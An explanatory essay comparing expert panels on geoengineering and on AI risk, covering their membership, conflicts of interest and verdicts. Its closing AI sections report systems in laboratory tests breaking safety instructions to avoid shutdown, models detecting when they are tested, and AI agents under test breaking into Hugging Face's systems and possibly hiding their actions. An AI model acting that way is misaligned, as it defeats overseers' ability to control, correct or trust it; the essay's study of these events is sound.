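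| Action advised | Better screening of DNA orders and wider discussion | "Prudent vigilance"; no moratorium or new regulations | Publish without the details | Publish both, one after clarifications | Do not create mirror bacteria; continue work on mirror molecules |
| What came later | No vote on a code; screening remained largely voluntary | No tracked recommendation fully addressed after 18 months | The board reversed its advice | The government agreed and both papers appeared; a funding pause on some similar work began in 2014 | Some funders ruled out support; most outside bodies accepted the warning without an independent test |

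## Geoengineering, 2009 to 2026

Scientists could advise against making mirror bacteria without giving up much. Geoengineering is harder to judge because its supporters want to use it against an existing danger, global warming. Reviewers who find it hazardous must still ask whether it would be worse than the warming it offset, and whether anyone should do the research needed to find out.

Geoengineering covers two kinds of intervention. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, for instance by using machines or by growing plants and burying the carbon. It tackles the cause of warming but would need decades to lower temperatures. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, would reflect a little sunlight back into space. It could cool the planet within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would remain and keep acidifying the oceans.

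*Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* (Quaas and Sovacool, 2025) lists several ways to reflect sunlight, including brightening clouds and placing mirrors in space. Researchers have mostly studied stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulfur gases about 20 kilometers up. The gases would form tiny reflective droplets.

The Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) gives the basic figures for offsetting warming by dimming the sun. The Earth takes in about 235 watts of sunlight per square meter on average. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 more watts, or 1.7% of that, so dimming the sun by roughly 2% would restore the balance. Dimming it that much might take 1 to 5 million tonnes of sulfur a year, less than a tenth of what the world's aircraft already carry.

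Volcanic eruptions show that the method would cool the planet but also have side effects. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by about 0.5°C at the peak, but less rain fell on land and the ozone layer thinned by about 2%. The droplets last only a year or two, so somebody would have to keep spraying. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming that the droplets had masked would return within a decade or two.

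### The Royal Society, 2009

The Royal Society began its review in 2008 because it worried that people were promoting geoengineering as a solution to climate change and that some experiments might break the law. John Shepherd, an earth scientist, chaired a working group of 12 that included both geoengineering researchers and experts from other fields. Ken Caldeira and David Keith were among the best-known researchers on solar geoengineering, and Andrew Watson studied fertilizing the ocean with iron to make it absorb more carbon. Three others studied the climate or the atmosphere. The rest were a mechanical engineer, an ecologist, a specialist in technology policy, the social scientist Steve Rayner and Catherine Redgwell, a professor of international law.

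The group's task was to assess how well each method might work, what side effects it might have, and what research and laws it would need. The group also held a one-day workshop with three outside experts on ethics and social science. One question there was whether people who change the climate on purpose need stronger evidence than people who are trying to stop changing it by accident.

The group rated stratospheric aerosols "high" for effectiveness, affordability and speed, and "low" for safety. It cited a computer model in which spraying weakened the Asian and African monsoons, which could threaten the food supply of billions of people. The Royal Society's press release, *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009), called the technologies "potentially dangerous and unproven".

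The group advised against using solar methods unless the world needed to cool quickly, and then only for a limited time alongside deep cuts in emissions. It also wanted international rules in place before any large-scale research that could affect other countries. But it asked the British government to fund research, including field trials, with about £10 million a year for ten years. The STEPS Centre, a research center on technology and development, considered the report important partly because it legitimized further research.

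A panel can therefore serve its members' interests without reassuring anybody. Researchers lose funding if everyone thinks a technology is well understood or if governments ban the work. The best verdict for them is that the technology is promising, poorly understood and too risky to use yet, which is roughly what the group concluded. But a disinterested group might well have concluded the same in 2009, because there was so little evidence.

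### Asilomar again, 2010

In March 2010 more than 150 scientists, lawyers and others met for five days at the conference center where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. According to the invitation letter, quoted in slides from the ocean research network OCB (2017), the goal was to propose ways "to minimize risk associated with scientific experimentation". The organizers thus assumed that experiments would go ahead.

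Oceanographer Margaret Leinen developed the conference through the Climate Response Fund, a nonprofit she led, according to PR Newswire's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*. She had worked for Climos, a company that hoped to sell carbon offsets from ocean fertilization. Her son, Dan Whaley, had founded Climos and was its chief executive.

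A critic writing for Common Dreams (2010) pointed to the family tie and the company's pending patents, and argued that people usually write voluntary guidelines to fend off "involuntary" regulation. Earlier that month, campaigners had objected in ETC Group's *Carta abierta al Climate Response Fund* (2010) that private interests were organizing the meeting.

Some insiders were just as worried. Caldeira (2010), in *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*, a discussion on an email list, said he could not attend unless the Fund promised not to pay for field tests or pass money to companies such as Climos. He had no complaint about the scientific committee, which Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute headed, but he feared that the Fund would use the scientists' reputations to raise money.

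On March 19, three days before the conference opened, the Fund's board promised never to pay for field experiments. Keith wrote that this settled his concerns. Caldeira noted that the board had not made the second promise but said he no longer minded how it spent its money. Whaley replied that Climos had taken part honestly in treaty negotiations and wanted regulation because the field could not advance without it. He added that anyone who patents a way to remove carbon is betting that somebody will pay for it. Whaley had a point, since Keith had founded a company the year before to capture carbon dioxide from the air.

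The conference's final report called for more research and warned of severe consequences if the world did not respond aggressively to climate change, according to KQED's *Geoengineering Report*. The organizers recommended that research serve the public good, be open, and give the public a say. Rayner, Redgwell and three colleagues had drafted similar principles at Oxford in 2009, without the Fund's involvement. The convener's ties damaged trust in the meeting, but there is little sign that they changed its recommendations.

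### The American academies, 2015 and 2021

In 2015 a committee of the US National Academies published two reports, one on removing carbon dioxide and the other on reflecting sunlight. Federal agencies, including part of the intelligence community, helped pay for them. Marcia McNutt, a geophysicist, chaired the 16-member committee. Caldeira and several other members had worked on solar geoengineering, but the committee also included a historian, an expert on nuclear policy and a retired admiral.

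The panel's main job was a technical evaluation, and it was blunter than the British group had been. It recommended against using solar methods "at this time" at a scale that would alter the climate. It preferred research that would also improve climate science more broadly, and it wanted a public discussion of which experiments needed new rules. Its members avoided the word "geoengineering" because "engineering" implied more control than anyone would have.

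A second committee, with 16 members and chaired by Chris Field of Stanford University, reported in 2021. At least four members worked on solar geoengineering, and others were experts in law, ethics or public policy. The committee recommended that the United States spend $100–200 million over five years on a research program, with "exit ramps" for ending it if the results were bad or the public objected. It said scientists should release substances outdoors only when they could not get the information any other way. The committee did not recommend deployment and said the program should not be designed to lead to it.

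The later committee sounded more favorable to research, but its sponsors had asked it for a research agenda and rules to govern the research. It could have recommended doing no research, but that would have meant defying them.

### Europe's advisers, 2024

In 2023, the European Commission asked its advisers the broader question of how to deal with the risks and opportunities of both research and deployment, and how to govern them. Seven chief scientific advisers and a separate group of ethicists answered in December 2024. The scientific advisers came from many fields, and none was known mainly for work on solar geoengineering, so their advice came close to an outside review. They relied on an evidence report by a larger group of academics, co-chaired by Johannes Quaas, an atmospheric scientist, and Benjamin Sovacool, a social scientist.

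The advisers called for an EU-wide moratorium on deployment and for international talks to prevent deployment by other countries. They accepted responsible research but did not propose a large program, and they wanted the evidence reassessed every five to ten years.

Such a moratorium would be hard to write. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) points out that governments would have to define the banned activities, decide how large an experiment could be, and agree on how the ban would end. A ban without a time limit could be difficult to lift even if scientists resolved the uncertainties.

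The American and European groups broadly agreed that solar geoengineering could disrupt rainfall, damage the ozone layer, provoke conflict and cause rapid warming if it stopped. None of them thought it was ready to use. They differed mainly on how much research to do, and the groups with more geoengineering researchers were more enthusiastic. But those groups had also been asked more directly what research was needed, so it is unclear whether their members or their instructions explain the difference.

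### Two experiments and their overseers

Outside oversight had more visible effects on individual experiments. The first example was SPICE, a British project that began in 2010. Its engineers planned to hold up a kilometer-long hose with a tethered balloon and pump about a bathtub's worth of water through it. They wanted to see how the hose behaved, as a step toward a much longer one that could deliver particles to the stratosphere.

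The research councils funding SPICE required the test to pass a "stage-gate" review, in which a panel decides whether a project may continue. The social scientist Phil Macnaghten chaired a mixed panel, which met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but it wanted more work on the other three criteria: explaining the project clearly, considering where it might lead, and finding out what the public thought.

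The funders postponed the test that September while campaigners were calling for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, canceled it. Before the project began, two people connected with it had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system, and not everyone else on the team had known. The Royal Society's authors describe this undisclosed conflict of interest as a key reason for the cancellation. Watson also complained that there were no clear rules for such experiments.

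Harvard went further by appointing overseers for its own project, SCoPEx. Frank Keutsch, Keith and their colleagues wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it spread and reacted. In 2019 Harvard set up an advisory committee chaired by Louise Bedsworth, a California state official. None of the members worked on the experiment, but all were based in the United States.

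The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and three Swedish environmental groups called for the flight to be canceled. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the committee had no Swedish member. They also argued that the approach carried catastrophic risks and could weaken efforts to cut emissions. On March 31 the committee advised postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

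Neither test posed a noticeable danger to the environment, and almost nobody disputed this. Both would probably have gone ahead if reviewers had considered only physical harm. Widening the remit had a large effect because the objections concerned patents, consent and what the experiments might lead to.

This kind of oversight applies mainly to people who submit to it. In 2022, while SCoPEx was stalled, a small British project released 400 grams of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere from a balloon. The Royal Society found no peer-reviewed results from it.

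### Did the same few people supply and judge the evidence?

In his 2010 book *Hack the Planet*, the journalist Eli Kintisch called the small group of scientists at the center of the field the "geoclique". Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on ethics, later adopted the term, using Caldeira and Keith as his main examples. He complained that the same scientists did the research, advised the philanthropist Bill Gates on funding it, and told governments what to do about it.

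The membership lists only partly support this. The Royal Society's 2009 group and the two American committees had 44 seats between them, filled by 42 people. Only Caldeira and Lynn Russell, an atmospheric chemist, served twice. Russell was on both American committees and had led a 2011 experiment that released smoke from a ship to study how particles affect clouds.

The overlap extended to the evidence. The Royal Society's group illustrated the likely effects of dimming the sun with maps from a model study that Caldeira had co-written. The maps suggested that dimming would reverse most of the changes in temperature and rainfall that carbon dioxide causes. At least three members of the 2021 committee, Douglas MacMartin, Katharine Ricke and Juan Moreno-Cruz, had published with Keith. In a field this small, a panel without any of Keith's co-authors might have lacked people who understood the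 models.

Defenders can reply that practitioners published long lists of dangers. In 2008 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers who simulates stratospheric spraying, wrote *20 Reasons Why Geoengineering May Be a Bad Idea*, which included drought, ozone loss, whiter skies, military use, human error and disputes over who would control the planet's temperature. The monsoon study that the Royal Society's group cited was also his. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist on the 2015 American committee, called the idea of using such methods "barking mad" in *Slate*.

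This is good evidence that the insiders did not hide the hazards. But Robock still favored research, as did nearly everyone else in the field. The overlap matters more for the question of whether the subject deserved more study, because some of the people who decided this studied it for a living.

### The campaign for non-use

In January 2022 a group of scholars, many of them specialists in politics and governance, published an open letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They asked governments to rule out deployment, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and stop funding the technology's development. Hundreds of academics signed the letter. On its website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, the campaign opposes efforts to explore "planetary techno-fixes" as a climate policy option.

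The campaigners argued that no system could fairly govern control of the planet's temperature for decades or centuries, and that the mere prospect of such control would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They did not claim to know of a physical hazard that the panels had missed. If they are right, no scientific result, including a better understanding of droplets, could make the technology acceptable.

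More than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, published an opposing letter in 2023. They argued that governments might be tempted to use the technology in an emergency and would need to know what it did. This is persuasive if governments would listen to the scientists, but the evidence that they would is not encouraging. In two studies described in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), politics and strategic rivalry tended to drive negotiations over deployment, and scientific experts were often overlooked. ARIA, the British government agency that paid for the studies, also funds research on the technology.

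### New assessments, 2025 and 2026

The Royal Society returned to the subject in 2025 with a working group chaired by the climate physicist Keith Shine. The group had much better models than its predecessors but came to a similar view of the hazards. It found robust evidence that a coordinated program could lower the average temperature and reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rain. Spraying in only one hemisphere, however, could seriously disrupt tropical rainfall. Even if a program worked as intended, detecting its effect on regional temperatures with confidence might take decades.

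Shine said solar geoengineering was "clearly not without risks" (quoted in Vibe 107.6's *Reflecting sunlight into space could buy time against global warming*), but that world leaders might one day judge it the least bad option. This time the Royal Society reviewed mainly the climate science and made no concrete policy recommendations, as Harvey (2025) reported in *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering*. Researchers at Cambridge, some of whose work ARIA was funding, nevertheless took the report as support, writing in the Centre for Climate Repair's *Royal Society releases report on solar radiation modification* (2025) that it highlighted exactly why they thought the subject was worth researching.

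Two months earlier, more than 40 experts, mostly polar scientists, had been far more negative in *Frontiers in Science*. They had asked whether five proposals, including stratospheric spraying, could protect the Arctic and Antarctic. In Kaufman's summary (*Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, 2025), they considered geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. A method might lower the world's average temperature and still fail to protect the poles.

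Experts were no closer to agreement in 2026. In September, a leading scientist argued that solar geoengineering was a serious option without fatal drawbacks, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). In November, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) concluded that international law weighs against using it. Other legal scholars, whom the Royal Society cites, think the precautionary principle requires governments to review all the evidence before they decide.

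### Who oversees the trials now

By late 2025, ARIA's £56.8 million program on climate cooling included five projects with planned outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice and spraying seawater to brighten clouds. One project will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere without releasing any. ARIA requires each team to show that its work is safe and to consult local people before starting outdoor experiments, and it has appointed a committee of outside advisers. But ARIA also chooses the projects and writes the rules, so its oversight is only partly independent.

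No single body oversees privately funded trials. In 2024, donor-funded researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. City officials learned the details late and stopped the work. Consultants hired by the city found no significant health risk, but the council voted against letting the spraying resume. As with SCoPEx, local consent mattered more than the measured hazard. Stardust, a start-up developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025, so some investors now stand to profit if governments deploy the technology.

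Much larger plans are on the table. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, argues that 60 years of scattered papers have not shown whether the world could ever use stratospheric spraying responsibly. Her organization's answer, Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, divides the work into phases with gates between them:

| Phase | Question | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
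| 0 | What does existing evidence show? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | Do small outdoor experiments match the models? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| 2 | Do the droplets spread around the world as predicted? | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion |
| 3 | Do the effects match predictions as cooling begins? | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

The first three phases would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. The last would in effect be deployment with careful monitoring, so it would matter greatly who decided whether the project could pass each gate. The 2009 group could separate research from use much more easily because nobody was then close to doing either on a large scale.

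Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a closed three-day summit that more than 250 people attended in Reykjavik in October 2026. A philanthropic group that funds research on climate emergencies organized it. Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati, who work on the governance of solar geoengineering, wrote in DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that only a small share of participants came from poorer and more vulnerable countries. They also noticed some participants pushing to move faster with fewer constraints.

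Overseers can also become part of a small field. Talati, for example, served on SCoPEx's advisory committee and was a contributing author of the Royal Society's 2025 briefing, according to DSG, the organization she founded. Her criticism of the Reykjavik meeting suggests that she is still willing to criticize the field.

### The panel records

The four earlier reviews:

| Fact | Royal Society, 2009 | Asilomar, 2010 | US committee, 2015 | US committee, 2021 |
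|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12: climate and geoengineering researchers, an ecologist, a social scientist, a lawyer and others | More than 150 scientists, lawyers and others | 16: mostly scientists, several from the field | 16: scientists, at least four from the field, and experts in law, ethics and policy |
| Convener | Royal Society | Climate Response Fund | National Academies, with federal funding | National Academies, with federal and private funding |
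| Remit | Effects, feasibility, side effects, research needs and legal issues | How to reduce the risks of experiments | Technical evaluation of proposed methods | A research agenda and rules for research |
| Verdict on the hazard | Stratospheric aerosols rated "low" for safety | No single verdict | Serious known and unknown risks | Serious risks that need study |
| Stated confidence | Low on regional effects | Low; more research essential | Low; too little known to deploy | Low; large gaps in knowledge |
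| Action advised | £10 million a year for research; no solar methods unless rapid cooling becomes necessary | Open research with public involvement | Limited research; no deployment | $100–200 million over five years, with exit ramps; no recommendation to deploy |
| What came later | British funders supported SPICE | Critics continued to question the convener's ties | A second committee wrote a research agenda | No US program of that size followed |

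The two newest reviews and the two bodies that oversaw experiments:

| Fact | European advisers, 2024 | Royal Society, 2025 | SPICE panel, 2011 | SCoPEx committee, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven scientific advisers from many fields, with a separate group of ethicists | Climate scientists, with a governance specialist among the contributors | Social scientists, natural scientists and engineers | US-based experts who did not work on the experiment |
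| Convener | European Commission | Royal Society | British research councils | Harvard |
| Remit | How to handle and govern research and deployment | The climate science, with an overview of governance | Whether a balloon test should proceed | Whether and how the experiment should proceed |
| Verdict on the hazard | Too risky and uncertain to deploy | Could reduce many climate risks but worsen some regional ones | The test itself was safe | No finding that the balloon flight was dangerous |
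| Stated confidence | Low on the effects of deployment | High on global cooling, low on regional effects | High on the safety of the test | No overall estimate |
| Action advised | Moratorium on deployment; responsible research | No policy recommendation; at best a supplement to cutting emissions | More work on public views and future uses | Postpone the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden |
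| What came later | The Royal Society's authors described how hard a moratorium would be to define | Researchers cited it in support of their work | The project leader canceled the test after the patent conflict | Harvard ended the project |

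## Panels on AI as a field, 2008 to 2026

Geoengineering researchers published long lists of their own subject's dangers, but in artificial intelligence the best-known warnings before 2008 came mostly from outsiders, including futurists, philosophers and novelists. One concerned an "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. Another concerned loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop the AI systems they have built.

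Four bodies considered these dangers between 2008 and 2026. The first two saw little cause for worry, while the last warned that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. AI improved enormously over the same years, and governments replaced AI researchers as the conveners, so the change in tone could have more than one cause.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 23 other participants. After several months of email and phone calls, 17 of them joined the chairs for a meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its association with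 the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA.

Accounts of the panel's membership differ. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) called the members computer scientists and leading AI researchers. A 2016 report from a later project of Horvitz's described them as AI experts joined by scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. The membership list supports the later account only slightly, because the panel was made up of AI practitioners. Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Rissland built programs that reason about legal cases, but both had worked on AI for decades.

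The panel also lacked some obvious candidates. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from the "machine ethics community" had attended the meeting. They had just published a book on machine ethics, so they may have felt overlooked. The panel did, however, have a subgroup on ethics and law.

The subgroup Waltz chaired discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake and how people might react to machines that imitate emotions. Tambe's subgroup covered shorter-term problems such as privacy and crime. McAllester's subgroup, called "Pace, Concerns, Control", discussed the intelligence explosion and loss of control.

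McAllester's subgroup started from fears "expressed by lay people" and spread by science fiction, though its members also read earlier work on the intelligence explosion. The panel as a whole was skeptical that an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or a large-scale loss of control would happen. It gave no probabilities or dates. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing the public's attention to more immediate problems.

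But members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work to help scientists judge how likely one was. This weakens the advice on public relations. If researchers still had to define the event and study its likelihood, they had little basis for assuring the public that it was improbable. They could reasonably have replied that the people predicting an explosion had not yet made a clear case for it, but that would have justified suspending judgment rather than reassuring the public.

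The panel took comfort largely from the field's slow pace. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced fast-moving developments and a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Researchers who regularly saw their programs fail had an honest reason to doubt that the programs would soon take over.

The panel did better on shorter-term dangers. Tambe's subgroup warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that could learn and reason about its victims, and recommended defensive research before there was any evidence of such attacks. By 2026 criminals were using AI in cyberattacks.

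### What changed Selman's mind

About five years after the panel met, its co-chair, Selman, gave a talk on why opinion had shifted. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings "came from outside AI", and members had found them too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

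The main reason he gave was that computers had begun to see and hear. For 50 years researchers had written programs that could plan or reason if somebody gave them a description of the world, but robots could not produce that description themselves. Even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race for Thrun's team in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines could perceive, researchers could apply decades of earlier work on planning and reasoning.

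Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, had made this possible. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman conceded that the field had not predicted their success and that many researchers had given up on them. The admission is awkward for the panel, which had relied on its members' sense of the field's pace. Their close knowledge of the methods of 2009 didn't help them foresee which method would matter in 2014.

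Selman still doubted whether machines would acquire common sense. He gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and asked whether "it" meant the ball or the table. Current chatbots answer such questions easily.

He also explained why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists. Recombinant DNA had posed an immediate risk, and physical containment was a big step toward dealing with it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behavior or a separate AI module to monitor it.

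### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought many of the panel's topics needed more than one meeting. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long program with a new panel every five years, which he and his wife endowed. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control among 18 topics. Horvitz asked whether it could happen and what research might prevent it, but also wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". Elsewhere he asked whether such anxiety might slow or shut down valuable AI research. He expected the harm from deploying useful AI too slowly would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

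Stone chaired the first panel, which had 17 members and reported in September 2016. He, Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe had all served on the AAAI panel. The new panel was mixed. Most members were AI researchers, but it also included an economist, a law professor and a scholar of regional development.

The panel was asked to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. The panel thought regulating AI in general would be misguided, because the risks differed so much between uses, and warned that public fear could slow the technology down or drive it underground. But it wanted governments to hire more technical experts and pay for research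 on fairness, privacy and security.

This was two years after Selman had said that opinion in the field was changing. The new panel may have sounded so much like the old one because some members served on both, but its remit may also have contributed. A group asked to describe city life 14 years ahead has little reason to spend time on superintelligence. The word "imminent" also made the claim modest enough that someone worried about 2040 could have accepted it.

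### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and commissioned a scientific report on the safety of general-purpose AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. Earlier in 2023 he had begun warning publicly that AI could threaten humanity.

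More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), Bengio, the chair, had authority over the report's scope and selected its writers and senior advisers.

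The public knows little about how the organizers handled conflicts of interest. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio had founded, to employ people to work on the report. The government did not open the contract to competition. Officials assessed it for conflicts of interest, as British law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law only required confirmation that the assessment existed.

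The first full edition came out in January 2025. Its writers reported broad agreement that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be great. In the second edition, published in February 2026, the writers still thought current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but saw early signs of them. AI models had become more likely to detect when someone was testing them, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. At a session on the report that month, summarized in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio named AI agents as a key emerging risk. These systems can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet,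 and interact with one another with little human supervision.

The two editions of Bengio's report presented disagreement much more openly than the AAAI panel had. They described the range of opinion and where current systems stood within it, while the AAAI chairs had summarized an overall mood.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body, in August 2025. The selection of members was unusually open. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The secretary-general proposed 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

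The panel is mixed. Most members are computer scientists, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists a philosopher, an expert on children's rights and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The panel's remit covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI but excludes military uses, and it may not prescribe policy.

Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl says UN officials assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including members stepping aside from certain matters. The rules did not exclude employees of AI companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*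 (2025) had recommended choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

The panel published its first findings on July 1, 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Members wrote that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions. To avoid being shut down, systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions. The panel warned that the risk of losing control of AI agents would grow "significantly" as people gave them more freedom to act. It did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

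The works the panel cited on control included a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute, was among the outsiders giving the kind of warning the AAAI panel had discounted.

The two panels also treated the intelligence explosion differently. According to a United Nations transcript of the July press conference, Bengio called a future in which AI designs better AI one of several plausible scenarios and said he did not know whether it would happen. The AAAI panel might have reached a similar position if it had only called for more research, but it also wanted to reassure people. Bengio instead concluded that governments should prepare for the possibility.

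Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 people who have to agree move toward the center, and that the most contested claims needed the most evidence. If she is right, a large mixed panel may understate a danger that only some members take seriously. It would also leave out reassuring views held by a minority, so readers cannot tell from the text whether compromise made the findings more or less alarming.

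### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel wrote its first thematic brief about the break-in and released it unedited on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' press release for the brief, Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

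The panel's default interpretation of the incident was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities. It also raised a more serious possibility, that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better security would deal with much of the first problem, but an agent that understood the safeguards might plan around them.

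People stopped the agents, so the incident is stronger evidence that containment can fail than that people cannot regain control afterward. The panel seems to have recognized this. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable, and it said that stopping these agents gave no assurance about more capable systems.

The brief received less scrutiny than a full report would. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* noted that the panel's thematic briefs would face less scientific review than its annual reports. Publishing quickly is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it gives the panel less time to find out what happened in a dramatic event.

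### Too close to industry, or to its critics?

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues said in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the UN had asked the public to trust the panel's members without showing why they should be trusted. They pointed out that the report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and included no individual declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

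Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document, and that it relied on evidence from AI companies after warning that companies test their own products. The second complaint is partly justified. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* pointed out that the report's box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies largely on Anthropic's own pages and a blog post by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws. Tucker and colleagues were less fair about the panel's figures for how quickly AI agents are improving at long tasks, which came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, although it depends on companies for early access to their models.

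Tucker and colleagues' last main complaint was about the report's priorities. It emphasized catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI and said less about the inequalities that existing systems cause, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt anyone's integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities. Dignum had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

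In September 2026, Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, but that does not show that they affected the findings.

It is also unclear which way such ties would push a panel. For example, the early backers of LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to develop safer AI, included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Both backers have spent heavily on warning about AI catastrophes. A panel member who wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger, play down one company's part in it, or both.

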